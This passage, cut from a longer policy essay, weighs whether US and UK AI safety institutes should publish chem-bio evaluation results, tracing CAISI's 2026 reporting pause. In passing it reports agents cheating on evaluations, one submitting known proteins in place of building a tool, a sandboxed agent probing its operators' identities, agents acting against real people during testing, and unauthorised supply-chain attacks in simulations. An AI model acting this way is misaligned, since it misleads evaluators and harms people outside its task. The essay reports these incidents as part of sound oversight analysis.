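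On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials, including the White House's National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. The centre was to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

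This was a pause tied to the order, and the Journal's sources apparently gave no end date. Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross on 30 June asking him to let the centre publish again.

Meanwhile, the government took much stronger action on models than it ever had before, but published no test results to explain it. On 12 June the Commerce Department's export-control bureau sent Anthropic a directive that led the company to suspend public access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide within ninety minutes, according to *Complaint* (2026), a court filing by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates over government power. The bureau lifted its controls on 30 June.

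### The unreleased framework

The administration finished the section 3(b) framework by its deadline at the start of August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. A White House official would not describe the contents to Axios, saying of unclassified material, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). A day later, three people familiar with the discussions said the White House had no plans to release the framework (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

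Some of the contents leaked after officials went through the document with companies on 4 August. The framework covers only closed, state-of-the-art models that pose national security risks, people briefed on the meetings told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). During the review period, access to a model would be limited and logged, and officials from several agencies would take part. Officials encouraged companies to submit nearly finished models.

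Two gaps in these accounts matter for chemistry and biology. The people briefed said the framework doesn't clearly define a national security risk, so outsiders cannot tell whether a model that was unremarkable at hacking but very good at virology would count as one. The framework is also supposed to set the confidentiality and nondisclosure rules for the government's access, which could determine whether the centre may publish anything about a model it sees early. For now, only the participants know these rules.

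On 7 August, Protect Democracy requested the text, the list of participants and the legal basis under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many government records. It sued four agencies on 1 September. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the National Cyber Director's office later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

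Even if Protect Democracy won its case completely, the result would reveal little about chem-bio testing. The case concerns how the government decides who gets access to a model, and Protect Democracy did not ask for test results or the classified benchmarks or thresholds. It also sued the Commerce Department's export bureau, not the part of the department that houses the centre.

### What came out after 9 June

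The Associated Press reported on 8 November, in the story ABC News carried, that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Yet the GLM-5.2 assessment came after the order to pause. Its cover is dated 8 July, and CAISI (2026) released it on 17 July, more than five weeks after the Journal's story. It was also prepared after the order, since Z.ai had not released the model by 9 June. The text gives the company's market value as of 17 July, so someone was still updating it on the day of its release.

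Both accounts can be right if the pause had an exception, or if officials relaxed it for a while. An exception for Chinese models is the simpler explanation, because the Action Plan included an instruction for the centre to publish on them. Budd had also singled out the centre's work on Chinese models for praise in a letter that had reached the White House by then. But an exception does not explain why the reports stopped, because other strong Chinese models came out after July, including Kimi K3, which the UK institute tested and wrote about by name. On 24 November, the US centre's home page still featured its assessment of GLM-5.2.

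Loss of staff and leadership may help explain the halt. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, reported on 21 July that the centre's director, Chris Fall, had resigned after three months. Fall's predecessor had lasted only days. The head of NIST has since doubled as acting director, according to the Associated Press, and other staff have left. No official appears to have explained the July exception or the silence after it.

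The GLM-5.2 report also includes hacking scores for Mythos Preview, one of the American models whose possible misuse reportedly worried officials in June. On a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview earned 57% of the available points and GLM-5.2 21%. Publishing these scores in July is hard to reconcile with the idea that the pause was meant to hide what American models can do. If they could be published, the pause was either narrower than the first reports suggested or applied inconsistently.

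The centre has also kept publishing guidance. By 5 December NIST had posted practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, along with a draft guide to measuring uplift that is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. The draft could well influence how others run chem-bio uplift studies, but it does not report on any model. The newest chemistry results linked to the centre, from the DualChem question set, came from its partner Scale AI.

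NIST's news list also includes a joint exercise by the British and American institutes, posted some time after the DeepSeek V4 Pro report in May. The entry has no date, so it could have been posted before or after the pause.

As of early December 2026, the centre is still publishing, but it has not released a model assessment since 17 July. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that officials recently asked the centre to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement.

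### Whether chemistry and biology were the reason

No official appears to have publicly given a chemical or biological reason for the pause. The White House told the Journal in June only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. The Journal came closest to giving such a reason, reporting, according to Gizmodo's summary, that the directive came amid growing concern that models could assist with cyberattacks or the development of biological weapons. That describes the mood in Washington but not the officials' reasons for the directive.

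The other evidence suggests that concern about hacking prompted the halt. The National Cyber Director helped give the instruction, officials tied it to an order about cybersecurity, and the only benchmarks the order is known to classify measure hacking ability. Most likely, a decision about cyber risk covered all the centre's model reports and so also stopped its reporting on chemistry and biology. This is an inference, and an unpublished chem-bio concern could have played a part.

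The pause caused little direct loss to the public record on chemistry and biology, because the centre had already gone about 18 months without publishing a biology test of a new American model and had never published a chemistry one. The only biology misuse test in its three reports on Chinese models came out after the pause began. But the pause cut off the chance that the centre would publish more, just as its new agreements gave it more models to test.

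## The case for withholding

Neither government appears to have published a full defence of secrecy in chem-bio testing. Officials have given some reasons briefly, in a founding paper or a results report, and outside researchers on AI security have added others. Together they make six arguments, all of which rely on the fact that a finding can do good without being public. The UK government said in its factsheet on the Trends Report that the findings the institute shares privately help strengthen the safeguards on real systems. If a company fixes a weakness after a private warning, the public is safer even if the finding is never published.

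The six reasons for withholding protect different things. The table shows which of a report's seven layers an institute could withhold for each reason.

| Reason | Test items | Grading | Method | Scores | Model names | Conclusion about risk | Fact of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Yes | Yes | Ways round safeguards | No | Rarely | No | No |
| Attention | Yes | Yes | Partly | If listed by task | Partly | If specific | Rarely |
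| Test integrity | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Classified knowledge | If based on secrets | If based on secrets | Partly | Sometimes | No | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Company access | No | No | Details of the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Before release |
| Evaluator security | No | No | Details of the institute's systems | No | No | No | No |

### Misuse

Imagine a test of whether a chatbot can teach someone to bake sourdough. Every model knows what flour is, so a good test-writer asks about the points where beginners' loaves fail. Each question describes a failed loaf and asks what went wrong, and the answer key explains the failure and how to fix it. Anyone who got hold of the test would have a list of the hard parts of baking and how to get each one right.

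Evaluators write chem-bio troubleshooting questions in much the same way, and a better test would be more useful to someone seeking to cause harm. The answer key may even be more useful than a hired specialist's advice, since human experts scored below 50% on the troubleshooting questions in the Trends Report. A rubric poses the same danger because it lists what a complete answer must contain.

In December 2025, the UK institute cited the risk of misuse as its reason for withholding its "high-risk" tasks. People who want much more openness also accept this reason. McCaslin and colleagues wrote their reporting checklist to make evaluations more transparent, but they tell developers to leave sensitive details out of public reports where necessary. They flagged the checklist entries most likely to cause problems and warned that unflagged entries could cause them too.

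The argument also applies to part of the method, because prompts that get round a model's safeguards for an evaluator would do the same for a criminal. In February 2024 AISI showed that it could report such a finding without publishing the prompts. Working with the British company Faculty AI, it found that basic prompting broke some models' safeguards immediately, and that more sophisticated techniques took a couple of hours and were within reach of fairly low-skilled people. The argument applies to model names only when a result shows whose safeguards are weakest, and publishing a score does not give anyone chemical knowledge.

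One objection to withholding the answer key is that attackers can ask the models instead. By the end of 2025 the best model far outscored the experts on those troubleshooting questions, so someone using it would already have most of what the key contains. Defenders of secrecy can reply that a chatbot may refuse, and that its answers include mistakes a novice can't spot, while specialists have checked every line of the key. This reply has weakened since 2024 and gets weaker as models become more accurate. It is weakest for open-weight models, whose refusals users can remove. The two sides disagree about how much a checked answer would help someone who already has an unchecked one.

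### Attention

Even if an institute published only the titles of its test tasks, without the questions and answers, the list would be an attention hazard. A government has paid specialists to work out which routes to a weapon are worth worrying about, and an attacker who read the titles could skip some of that work.

McCaslin and colleagues mention attention hazards alongside information hazards. The idea also appears in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. Hurel and colleagues drew up a matrix of what could go wrong when outside testers get access to companies' private models. For evaluation data and results, one entry is that threat models, which describe who might attack and how, could help attackers choose targets. They rated the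 contribution to "weaponisation" as low, meaning that the access affects the risk only indirectly or to a limited extent.

That rating is limited evidence. The matrix covers private testing companies and independent researchers, not government bodies, and it deals with AI security in general without rating the contents of chemistry tests. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and based them on published research, reported incidents and expert consultations, in a project that Google supported.

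The attention argument has no natural stopping point, because nearly any statement about chem-bio testing draws attention to a possible threat, including the statement that a government does it. AISI has disclosed that it tests models on viral recovery and plasmid design, so it evidently tolerates some attention hazard and draws the line at finer details, as with the "anonymised tasks" in its image tests. McCaslin and colleagues would draw the line elsewhere. The first item on their checklist is an explanation of which threat each test is relevant to, because a reader who doesn't know that cannot tell what the score means.

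A short, current list from government specialists would be more focused and consistent than the open literature on chemical and biological weapons, which is large and uneven, even though a sceptic would point out that scientists and historians have been adding to it for decades. Withholding also has a practical problem. Readers can infer from a visible redaction that something on that line matters, so an institute that took attention hazards very seriously would leave things out without marking the gap, and outsiders would not know there was anything to ask about.

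### Test integrity

An institute also has reason to hide a question that could never hurt anyone. Once people can read a test, it may stop working. Contamination happens in steps:

1. The institute posts a question and its answer. Other people copy them into papers, code collections and forum posts.
2. A developer gathers text from the web to train its next model, and some of the copies come along with it.
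3. Training adjusts the model to predict that text, so the model gets better at producing this particular answer after this particular question.
4. An evaluator asks the question. The model reproduces the answer, and the grader marks it correct whether or not the model could have worked it out.

Publishing test questions can raise a model's score substantially. On a 200-question test, a model that can answer half the questions without memorising them would score 50%. If it has memorised the answers to 40, it gets those right plus half of the other 160, which makes 120, or 60%. If specialists average 55%, the evaluator would wrongly report that the model had overtaken them. Models trained before the questions went online would get no such help, so some of the apparent progress between generations would also be false.

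Developers can also tune a model to a known test on purpose. McCaslin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, which found that companies had tested several variants of a model in order to overfit to a specific benchmark of general ability. On a test of dangerous knowledge, where a company would rather score low, it could train its model to fail or refuse the known questions without changing its answers to similar ones. This is probably a worse problem than memorised answers, because it hides a real danger instead of causing a false alarm.

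Evidence from 2026 that publishing tests makes their results less reliable is suggestive but indirect. The US centre's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, some of them private, showed the model much further behind the leading American models than DeepSeek's own figures did. Tuning to public tests could explain the gap, but so could a different choice of tests. In July AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Cheating covers more than looking up answers, but an agent that takes shortcuts and has a web browser could easily use a published answer key. GPT-5.6 Sol did something close to this in the *ReproBAIT* experiment, when it submitted known proteins instead of building the tool.

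Contamination is a well-understood risk, but no institute appears to have measured it in a chem-bio test and published the result. AISI came closest in May 2024, when it compared public and private hacking puzzles. It found no visible sign of contamination in the public puzzles, though it had only ten private ones for comparison.

Keeping questions private also has a drawback, because outsiders can't judge their quality. An institute can reduce this problem by publishing a few examples, which affects only a few points of the score, and by releasing old questions when it stops using them. Retired questions no longer need to be secret to protect the test. They may still need to be secret to prevent misuse, unless they are harmless. AISI's 600 questions from 2024 included a whole area of textbook biology. If the institute has retired those, neither concern gives it much reason to keep them private.

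Protecting test integrity is a different reason for withholding than preventing misuse, though official language tends to blur the two. AISI's February 2024 rules put the risk of manipulation in the same short passage as the limits on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. Many readers will assume the whole passage is about keeping weapons from people who would misuse them. A contaminated test makes the government's measurements less reliable, but it affects public safety only indirectly, since it doesn't help anyone build a weapon.

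### Classified knowledge

When the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology founded the UK institute, it wrote that only governments can run evaluations on national security issues, because these "require access to very sensitive knowledge". The institute later listed the same ability among the advantages of state-backed testing, and CEPA, a Washington think tank, gives it as a reason why national institutes matter.

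A specialist who knows from secret records why a weapons programme failed can write a good test question about it. Publishing the question would reveal the fact and show that the state knows it, and might hint at how the state found out. A foreign government could compare a full set of such questions with its own work and see which parts of that work the state had not detected.

Even the grading can reveal a secret, because if officials say that a model correctly answered a question about it, they have confirmed it. So this argument can justify withholding a narrow score or conclusion, which the misuse argument usually cannot. An average over hundreds of questions would rarely reveal anything secret.

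The argument applies to less of what governments withhold than it might seem to. The US centre's remit is to lead unclassified evaluations, and AISI said its 2024 questions drew on textbooks, research papers and laboratory experience. Classification can explain why the TRAINS taskforce, which includes weapons laboratories, has published no answer keys, but it doesn't explain withholding information about a test built from open sources.

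It is also the hardest of the six arguments to check, because the officials who might be embarrassed by a finding may also help to decide whether it is secret. The founding paper complained that most evaluations of advanced models took place inside the companies, where governments and outsiders could not verify the results. The same objection applies to a secret government test, because the public has to trust the government's account instead of a company's.

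Defenders of withholding can fairly answer that a government has no product to sell, and that the alternative is to leave out the people who know most about the danger. A government could also partly meet the objection, without giving up much, by publishing the unclassified part of its testing in full and stating that a classified part exists. Saying how many models went through the classified part would give a foreign power very little useful information.

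### Company access

Both institutes see unreleased models because companies let them. If an institute published something that gave away trade secrets or made a company look reckless, the company could stop giving it early access. Informing the public about one model could therefore prevent the government from learning about the next.

The UK institute's design reflects the concern that companies would soon stop sharing information with a body that published everything they told it, though officials have not put it so bluntly. The founding paper describes information sharing as voluntary. It notes that competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what companies can tell one another, and suggests that the institute could act as a "trusted intermediary".

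Companies have real secrets to protect. Hurel and colleagues point out that rivals can learn from evaluation results what a model can do and where its developer is heading, a risk they rate as medium. The contract terms they suggest for private testers give an idea of what companies want. Testers would have to protect intellectual property, destroy data, and tell the developer about any dual-use ability they discover within a set number of hours. The equivalent terms for American government testing are unknown because the White House has not released its framework.

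Access proved fragile in the autumn of 2026. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked the leading companies to withhold new models from the UK institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the White House wanted to be sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access and conclude that the institute can no longer take it for granted.

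Nothing in these accounts suggests that the institute lost access because it had published something, and there is some evidence that it did not. On 28 September, in the middle of the 17 days, the institute reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which means tampering with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. The finding was presumably unwelcome to OpenAI, but six weeks later the institute was testing an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

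This is one case, and OpenAI may have seen the text in advance. A company might also react much more strongly to a report that its chatbot could help someone make a nerve agent. Still, the institutes have offered no evidence as strong as this for the opposite view, that publishing unflattering results about named companies drives companies away.

Some critics would solve this problem by making access compulsory. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that this would need legislation, and a British law would have to bind companies whose models and staff are mostly in the United States. Until such a law passes, the institutes need companies to cooperate voluntarily. That is a better reason for silence before a release than after it, because once a model is on sale, rivals can test it themselves and a published score reveals much less.

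Withholding information to keep access to companies' models serves public safety indirectly, by helping the institute see the next model. Like protecting test integrity, it is not itself a public safety reason, although information withheld for either reason can be labeled "sensitive." It also serves companies that don't want findings about them published, and an outsider who sees an unnamed model in a chart can't tell which purpose the missing name serves.

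### Security of the evaluator

An institute that tests AI models for dangerous abilities accumulates material worth stealing: answer keys, ways around safeguards, and access to models with reduced safeguards. Keeping details of its systems secret makes an attack harder. Hurel and colleagues give evaluation data a high rating for accidental exposure, meaning that human or technical error could release sensitive findings and methods. They also place it among the kinds of access with the lowest overall risk, judging that stolen results would do less damage than a stolen model.

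Their example of an accidental exposure did involve a model. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to outside researchers it had approved as trustworthy, but the full model ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could download it.

The UK institute has also found weaknesses in its own safeguards. In April 2026 it placed an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, on its research platform. Despite precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name, a human operator's identity and a timeline of some of the institute's research. Agents later acted against real people and organisations during a hacking test, which the institute disclosed in August in its *Incident Report*.

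The institute then paused its riskiest hacking evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, describes three changes: tighter control of internet access, monitoring of tests while they run, and a review of how staff design the tests and their environments. The National Cyber Security Centre helped. By then the institute could resume most of its testing, although it had finished only the first phase of the work. The post does not report any leak of chem-bio material.

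These events support careful storage, but they are a poor reason to publish less. The institute itself told the public about the incident and explained its fixes in the hope of helping others. American agencies recommend the same approach. In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, two of the ten steps are to notify the government of an incident and to share information publicly. The US centre helped produce this guidance, which came out three months after the centre's last public assessment of a model.

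An institute can reasonably withhold its network layout, its login arrangements and the exact weakness that an agent exploited, at least until it has repaired that weakness. Security doesn't justify withholding scores or model names, because publishing them doesn't help a thief break in. Sending an answer key to an outside reviewer is riskier, since it puts another copy in another building. Evaluator security is therefore a stronger reason against sharing secrets with selected outsiders than against publishing results.

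## The case for publishing

Most people who want governments to publish more about chem-bio testing accept that some test questions should stay secret, but they object that governments withhold much more than the dangerous parts. They argue that this lets mistakes in the tests go unnoticed, reduces the pressure on companies to fix weak safeguards, and leaves outsiders unable to tell whether officials are withholding information because it is dangerous or because it is embarrassing.

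### Errors that outsiders find

The best-documented errors in a chemistry and biology test come from Humanity's Last Exam, a public set of 2,500 very hard questions in many subjects. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, the company that later built DualChem, organised it (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). The organisers barred questions about weapons, but the exam resembles a government question set, in which specialists write the questions and a grader compares each answer with a key.

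FutureHouse, the research group behind LAB-Bench, was testing its AI research assistants on Humanity's Last Exam when it noticed that some answers in the key looked wrong. It had chemistry and biology experts review the questions with help from its own research tools. The experts judged that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted 29% of the answers to text-only questions in those subjects, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. The forum post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025) quotes the review at length.

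FutureHouse blamed how the organisers chose questions. Contributors had to show that leading models got a question wrong before they could submit it, and reviewers did not have to check the full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. A question with a wrong answer key easily meets the first requirement, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong.

One question asked how long a single-dose ampule, a small sealed container of medicine, stays usable after someone opens it in a sterile setting. The answer key gave one hour. FutureHouse read the official standard and concluded that the one-hour limit applies to vials and that staff should use an ampule immediately. An independent expert agreed. FutureHouse suspected that the mistake came from a slide presentation that also misleads AI research tools. An error like this makes AI look better than specialists, because a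 tool that repeats it earns a point and a pharmacist who knows the rule does not. The main claims in the UK institute's Trends Report rely on comparisons between models and specialists.

FutureHouse had a stake in the result, since its tools were losing marks on these questions, but the organisers' own review of biology, chemistry and health questions still found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The organisers called this normal for difficult material. They calculated that the figure would rise to 25% if a single dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, which is close to the rule FutureHouse had used.

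*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a check of all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Only 668 passed unchanged. The researchers repaired another 1,143, some of which had faults only in the written explanation, and could not settle the remaining 689. Models typically scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the repaired exam. The researchers work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but the Qwen model they tested gained about as much as its rivals. The errors had hidden some of the models' ability, and similar errors in a test of dangerous knowledge would make a model look safer than it is.

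The biology errors were also hard to see from the questions alone. Among the biology and medicine questions that failed the first check, more than 92% were sound, but 38% had a wrong answer in the key. An institute that published sample questions without their answers would therefore not expose most such errors.

Mistakes in the answer key could change the UK institute's figures a lot. Its experts scored 38% on its private biology questions, which could mean that the questions are hard or that the key is faulty. If a fifth of the key's answers were wrong, those experts would have got almost half of the sound questions right. Outsiders cannot check the key, though nothing suggests that it is that bad. The institute does not appear to have picked questions for their ability to defeat AI, and experts spent up to an hour on each of its 2024 questions, which gave it a good chance to notice bad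 answers.

WMDP-Bio, a public test that deals more directly with weapons, has harmless multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological threats. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers then dropped every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. Outsiders can also judge whether a test measures the right thing. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argued that many WMDP questions look more like a science quiz than laboratory work.

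These cases show that outsiders find errors in public tests, but the people who run a private test can find them too. Epoch AI has published only twelve problems from its private mathematics test, FrontierMath. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), a June 2026 update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the test. But the maker of a private test can also publish scores from it while many of its problems are faulty, and the public learned of FrontierMath's errors only because Epoch AI announced them. Neither government institute appears to have published a list of corrections to its chem-bio questions.

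An institute could catch some errors without showing anyone its questions. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes an easy-to-run statistical check that flags suspicious questions, such as those with a wrong key or more than one reasonable answer, for experts to review. The check uses a record of which questions models got right or wrong, so an institute could run it privately, or publish the results for each numbered question and let others run it. Publishing those results could help developers work out which tasks to train for, though. SecureBio, the biosecurity group that worked with the UK institute on *ReproBAIT*, reports only overall scores to prevent this.

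### Pressure on companies

A hospital or university choosing a chatbot for its staff cannot use the Trends Report's finding that Model A had much weaker biology safeguards than Model B, because the report doesn't name the models. The maker of Model A can keep selling it without any customer, journalist or legislator asking why its safeguards were so weak.

The Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November compares AI testing with car safety testing. The US road safety agency crashes cars with dummies inside, analyses the results and shares the data with the public, so buyers can choose the safer car.

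The comparison with cars makes the argument look a little stronger than it is. People want a safer car because they will ride in it, but a hospital gains almost nothing directly from a chatbot that refuses to help a stranger make a weapon. Pressure for chem-bio safeguards would probably come less from ordinary buyers than from newspapers, legislators, and large customers worried about their reputation, and it is unclear how hard those groups would push.

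American officials have already accepted the argument when the model is Chinese. The AI Action Plan told the US centre to publish on Chinese models, and Senator Ted Budd praised the results because they help businesses avoid unsafe models. Those businesses would presumably find the same information about American models useful too.

Without government results, the public mostly depends on companies. Safety claims about AI still rely entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies pick, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). This is close to true for chemistry and biology but overstated for hacking, on which the UK institute has published reports.

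An evaluator can name models while keeping its questions and any dangerous details private, as SecureBio did in its published results for an unreleased OpenAI model. After SecureBio corrected for refusals, the model beat every earlier one on two biology tests except Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Those two refused between 35% and 90% of the questions but scored higher on the ones they answered. SecureBio also compared the model with human specialists and warned that the specialists often answered only part of a test.

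SecureBio's experience also weakens the claim that companies would withdraw access if evaluators published unflattering results. Under its principles for assessing models, developers may read a report in advance and mark confidential business information for removal, but may not cut a result because it makes them look bad. Companies have given SecureBio several models before release on these terms. SecureBio is smaller than a government, though, and a company might worry less about its findings.

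The UK institute's private warnings may well be enough to get a weakness fixed without public pressure, but readers of the Trends Report cannot tell whether Model A's maker fixed anything.

### Warnings for defenders

Some companies make DNA to order and screen the orders for dangerous sequences. A plain statement of what AI has made easier could help them, and they don't need the institutes' test questions. If people without laboratory training can now plan work that used to require a specialist, screeners have more reason to ask who a customer is and what the order is for. Biosecurity researchers and health officials could use the same information to decide where to focus their work.

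The UK institute published some findings of this kind in December 2025, on viral recovery and plasmid design. A screener would want to know, for example, whether models still struggle to put a plasmid's sequences in order. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the institute has published no update.

The most useful test for a defender would cover a whole process. One of the seven design principles in *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity test for AI agents, is that tasks should match the steps on a path to harm. The scores then show how far along the path a model could get and where it would fail. Another principle is that software, rather than a human or a model, should check the files an agent produces, so that other people can repeat the scoring.

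But a step-by-step table of scores would show attackers as well as defenders which step has become easiest, and this is the sort of attention hazard that worries officials. The defence argument therefore supports publishing broad statements much more strongly than publishing detailed scores. A statement such as "Novices can now troubleshoot this class of experiment with a chatbot" might be enough for a company to change its checks.

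Officials could also brief defenders privately, and the UK institute says it shares findings with allied governments. But a government has to know whom to brief. Many DNA companies, hospitals and public health agencies are in countries that are not close allies of Britain or the United States, and a private list will miss some of them.

### Telling security from politics

When an institute publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell why. It may have found something too dangerous to print, a company may have complained, an official may have disliked the result, or the institute may not have run a test. Critics raised this problem after the June 2026 halt in the United States, and members of Congress from both parties wrote to the administration about the centre.

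Budd, a Republican, wrote first. He asked Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, to let the centre continue its work and "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published". His office released the letter on 30 June in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Budd argued that open findings help later researchers and make American AI more competitive. He did not object to the NSA's new role, and wanted the agency and the centre to work together.

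Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August. His main concerns were censorship and leadership, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026). The Action Plan had told the centre to study whether Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and Khanna cited reports that it had stopped publishing those findings. He set a deadline of 1 September for answers to four questions:

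1. Why did the White House remove two of the centre's directors, why did the centre take down documents about its testing agreements, and why was it blocked from publishing model assessments?
2. How would the department respond to security problems with the Chinese model Kimi K3?
3. How would it measure the risks of Chinese open-weight models while the centre had no permanent director?
4. Would the centre test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship?

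Khanna's letter also changes the timeline of the halt slightly. Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP cite a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3's hacking abilities, which NIST published in late July, after the model came out. It is therefore the US centre's last known public assessment of a model, and it came shortly after the centre's GLM-5.2 report.

Neither letter appears to have received a public answer. The GLM-5.2 report came out 17 days after Budd's office released his letter, but nothing links the two. Neither Budd nor Khanna mentioned biology or chemistry, so their letters show that politicians in both parties want the centre to publish, but not that Congress wants to see chem-bio results.

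Khanna's complaint about censorship findings still supports the independence argument, because a report that a chatbot avoids criticising the Chinese government could not help anyone build a weapon. If officials did stop the centre from publishing such results, they had some reason other than preventing misuse. But the centre may instead have run fewer of these tests after losing staff, and outsiders cannot tell which happened.

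Five Democratic senators made a broader complaint in a letter of 3 August from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026). They pointed to the June directive that led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. Officials cited an undisclosed security concern, which they later described as a narrow finding about jailbreaks. The senators accepted that the concern may have been real, but argued that "even justifiable interventions can create broader harm" if the standards behind them are opaque. Customers who cannot predict when a model will be suspended may switch to a Chinese one.

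They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They also asked whether independent experts could take part in the government's benchmarking. A public answer with a classified annex would also suit a chem-bio report, since officials could publish the standard they applied and keep the evidence in the annex.

Publishing doesn't guarantee independence, however. A government that publishes only what suits it can mislead people more than one that says nothing. The US centre's reports, for example, covered only Chinese models. To show that politics had not shaped the results, an institute would have to decide what to publish before it sees them. SecureBio has a simpler rule that would also help. Whenever it redacts something, it says whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions.

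### Public trust

Some supporters of openness also argue that people will stop believing official warnings if the evidence stays hidden. SecureBio says that being open about its practices helps keep independent assessment credible, which is plausible, but it offers no survey or experiment in support. Openness could also reduce trust, since a reader who learns that experts dispute a fifth of a test's answers may trust the test less, even if its overall conclusion is sound.

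A fairly cheap experiment could test whether publishing the methods makes people more likely to believe an official warning. Researchers would show the same warning to several randomly chosen groups, give one group the methods, tell another that the government had withheld them for security reasons, and ask how much each group believed the warning. Without such results, trust is a weak reason to publish any particular layer of a report.

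### Which layers each argument needs

The arguments for openness require different disclosures, and the table lists them for each argument. It omits the public trust argument because supporters have not shown which disclosures would increase trust.

| Argument | Test items | Grading | Method | Scores | Model names | Conclusion about risk | Fact of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding errors | Yes, with answer keys | Yes | Partly | Ideally for each question | No | No | No |
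| Pressure on companies | No | No | Safeguards on or off | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Warnings for defenders | No | No | No | Broadly | Rarely | Yes | No |
| Independence | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes, or a reason for withholding it | Yes |

Only the argument about errors requires publishing the answer keys, which governments have the most reason to protect. The other arguments mainly require names, scores and conclusions. The main obstacle to publishing those is usually that governments rely on companies' voluntary cooperation, or in some cases that the information is classified.

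### Misreading and advertising

Officials also worry that people will misunderstand published results. The US centre's test of GLM-5.2 did not check accuracy, but a newspaper could easily report it as proof that the model knows how to make weapons. Readers could also take a low score as proof that a model is safe.

Publishing more detail often solves the problem. Readers could tell that the UK institute's headline about PhD-level expertise was overstated for chemistry only because the institute had published more than the headline.

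A more awkward problem is that companies could use published results as advertising, by quoting a good one out of context or boasting that a bad one proves how powerful their model is. But they can already do this with private findings in their system cards. SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's so that readers can compare them, and issues corrections when it finds mistakes. The UK institute could do the same for biology and chemistry, as it already does for hacking.

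Companies can also use a public test as a training target. In the comments on the forum post about Humanity's Last Exam, one person objected that improving benchmarks mainly helps companies build more capable models, because companies train towards whatever people measure. Another replied that decision-makers need to know how close AI is to enabling bioterrorism, and that they could learn this from private benchmarks. The objection is a good reason to keep a difficult biology test private, but a much weaker reason to withhold the scores.

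## The case for restricted sharing with independent checks

The arguments for secrecy and for openness mostly concern different parts of a report, so a compromise is possible. An institute could publish most of a report, withhold the dangerous parts, and let a trusted outsider read those parts and tell the public whether the work is sound.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute supports the first two steps. AISI described its paper *What information should AI evaluators share?* as a case for maximum transparency combined with "selective disclosure". Evaluators would explain why they built a test, which risk it addresses and where its results apply, but withhold chemical and biological datasets and successful jailbreaks. STREAM, the reporting checklist for chem-bio question sets, has the most detailed rules for the third step, the trusted outsider.

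### How STREAM treats withheld details

In August 2025, McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a set of 28 criteria for grading AI companies' reports. Four of the eight work at SecureBio or at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and the others include researchers at Stanford and at GovAI, a research centre. They wanted STREAM to do for AI companies what reporting guidelines have done for clinical trials. A grader gives a report a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion, and McCaslin and colleagues think the report allows independent scrutiny only if it earns the full point on all of them.

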